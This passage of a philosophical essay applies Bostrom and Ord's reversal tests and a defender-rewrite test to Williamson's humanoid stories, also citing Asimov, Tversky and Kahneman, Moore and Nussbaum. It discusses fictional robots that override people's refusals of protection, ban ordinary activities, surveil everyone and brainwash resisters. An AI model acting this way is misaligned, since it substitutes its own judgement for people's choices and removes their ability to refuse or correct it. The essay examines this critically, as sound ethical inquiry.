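For the humanoids, the relevant quantity is how far others may protect adults from risks they would choose to take. A reader who hates the humanoids' level of protection can ask whether we should have less protection than we do now, perhaps by repealing seat-belt laws and letting anyone practise surgery. Some libertarians would say yes, and they pass the test. A reader who says no needs a reason to think the present level is about right. One possible reason is that people have argued over these rules for decades and changed many that worked badly.

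The reversal test does little to defend the humanoids. Bostrom and Ord note that its result is less definite for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than within a narrow one. A reader can want more protection than we have now and still think banning wooden blocks goes too far. The test works better against someone who cites Williamson to oppose a small change, such as requiring cars to brake automatically.

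Bostrom and Ord also have a double reversal test. In their example, a poison that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. People take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before it arrived. It would be absurd to add more poison to stop this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as taking the therapy would have had if there had never been any poison. People who would take the therapy but not add more poison therefore have a strong initial reason to think the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

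The same test can separate safety from supervision. Suppose a disease makes people's bones so brittle that ordinary falls kill them, and the humanoids keep the death rate at today's level by watching everybody and banning most activities. Then the disease dies out. People could keep the humanoids and be much safer than we are, or send them away and go back to today's risks. Many would surely send them away. Habit wouldn't explain that choice, because by then they would be used to the humanoids.

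Now suppose that one injection had strengthened everybody's bones instead, and that once the disease had gone, it would keep people as safe as the humanoids could. Hardly anyone would want to reverse it. If people would keep the injection but dismiss the humanoids, they are objecting to the supervision, because both provide the same safety.

Bostrom and Ord deal only with consequences and leave room for other moral objections. Someone who thinks overriding a refusal is wrong in itself can accept everything the tests show about safety and still reject the humanoids.

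### Letting a defender write the story

Another test is to ask a defender of the target to rewrite the story, keeping the target and whatever follows from it but changing anything else they like. A critic then restores any consequences of the target that the defender left out. If the two still disagree about whether the world is good, the target is a likely reason. If even the defender's draft repels readers, their reaction is stronger evidence against the target, as it is with *Walden Two*.

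Williamson's text contains plenty of material for a defender of the humanoids. Underhill can barely pay for his daughter's music lessons, and his wife makes beds for lodgers because they need the money. The defender could begin the story five years later, with the debts gone and the girl learning from a teacher who never gets tired. Sledge would object that the humanoids are better than people at everything, including singing and chess, which must make people feel inferior. The defender could reply that computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still enjoy playing.

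Then Underhill asks for his tools. If a humanoid hands them over because he wants them, the defender has accepted the critic's demand that people be able to refuse protection. If the humanoid keeps them, the defender has to persuade readers that Underhill is better off without them, which may be possible for a chainsaw but will be harder for a screwdriver.

Asimov had already done something like this, since his robots follow similar rules and are mostly easy to like. He also saw the difficulty. In "Little Lost Robot", which *Astounding* also published in 1947, robots keep pulling workers out of radiation too weak to hurt them in the time they spend there. The company responds by building some robots with a weaker First Law. That causes other trouble, but his humans can at least change the rules.

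Williamson's second version is the novel *The Humanoids* (1949). Its hero fights the machines and loses, then wakes after thirty years with no wish to resist them. Kirkus Reviews, in a notice of a later edition, found the novel more hopeful than the original story. Williamson said he meant the ending to be tragic, as seen by people the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. The novel got about fifty newspaper reviews, and no two reviewers interpreted it the same way. Whatever Williamson intended, the novel is a poor defence of the humanoids, because its hero accepts them only after they have altered his mind. A fair rewrite would need to win readers over through characters whose minds the humanoids had left alone.

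### Where the tests can mislead

The altered versions can be as contrived as Williamson's original, since they rely on invisible nets and on planets that the humanoids promise never to visit. A reader may dislike the version with exits because they don't believe the promise, just as some of Weijers's students worried that Nozick's experience machine would break down.

Wording can also change the result. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent of participants chose to save the 200. When the researchers described the certain option as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent chose it. Similarly, a critic can say the humanoids respect people who send them away, while a defender can say they abandon those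 people to preventable deaths.

The order of the versions may also affect the verdict, as it did for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study. A reader who has just removed the brain surgery from the story may feel so relieved that the surveillance seems tolerable. Researchers could avoid this by giving each version to a different group. Someone reading alone can only try several orders and see whether the verdict stays the same.

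Changing one detail at a time can also hide the combined effect of many details. Underhill's life would hardly improve if the humanoids gave back only the darts, only the wooden blocks or only the cigarettes. Each ban still matters, because his life is unbearable from having so many of them. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and a life without any risks may be an example. It helps to change details in groups, for instance by lifting all the bans on sport or stopping all the surveillance at home.

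Martha Nussbaum argued in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that only a narrative can adequately express some truths about how to live. "With Folded Hands" partly supports her claim. The humanoids begin with a free trial and a polite warning about a red light, and many of their early steps sound reasonable. A list of their final rules wouldn't convey how Underhill came to have nothing left to do. But even readers who follow the whole story have to change it to find out whether the humanoids' goal or their sales methods trapped him.
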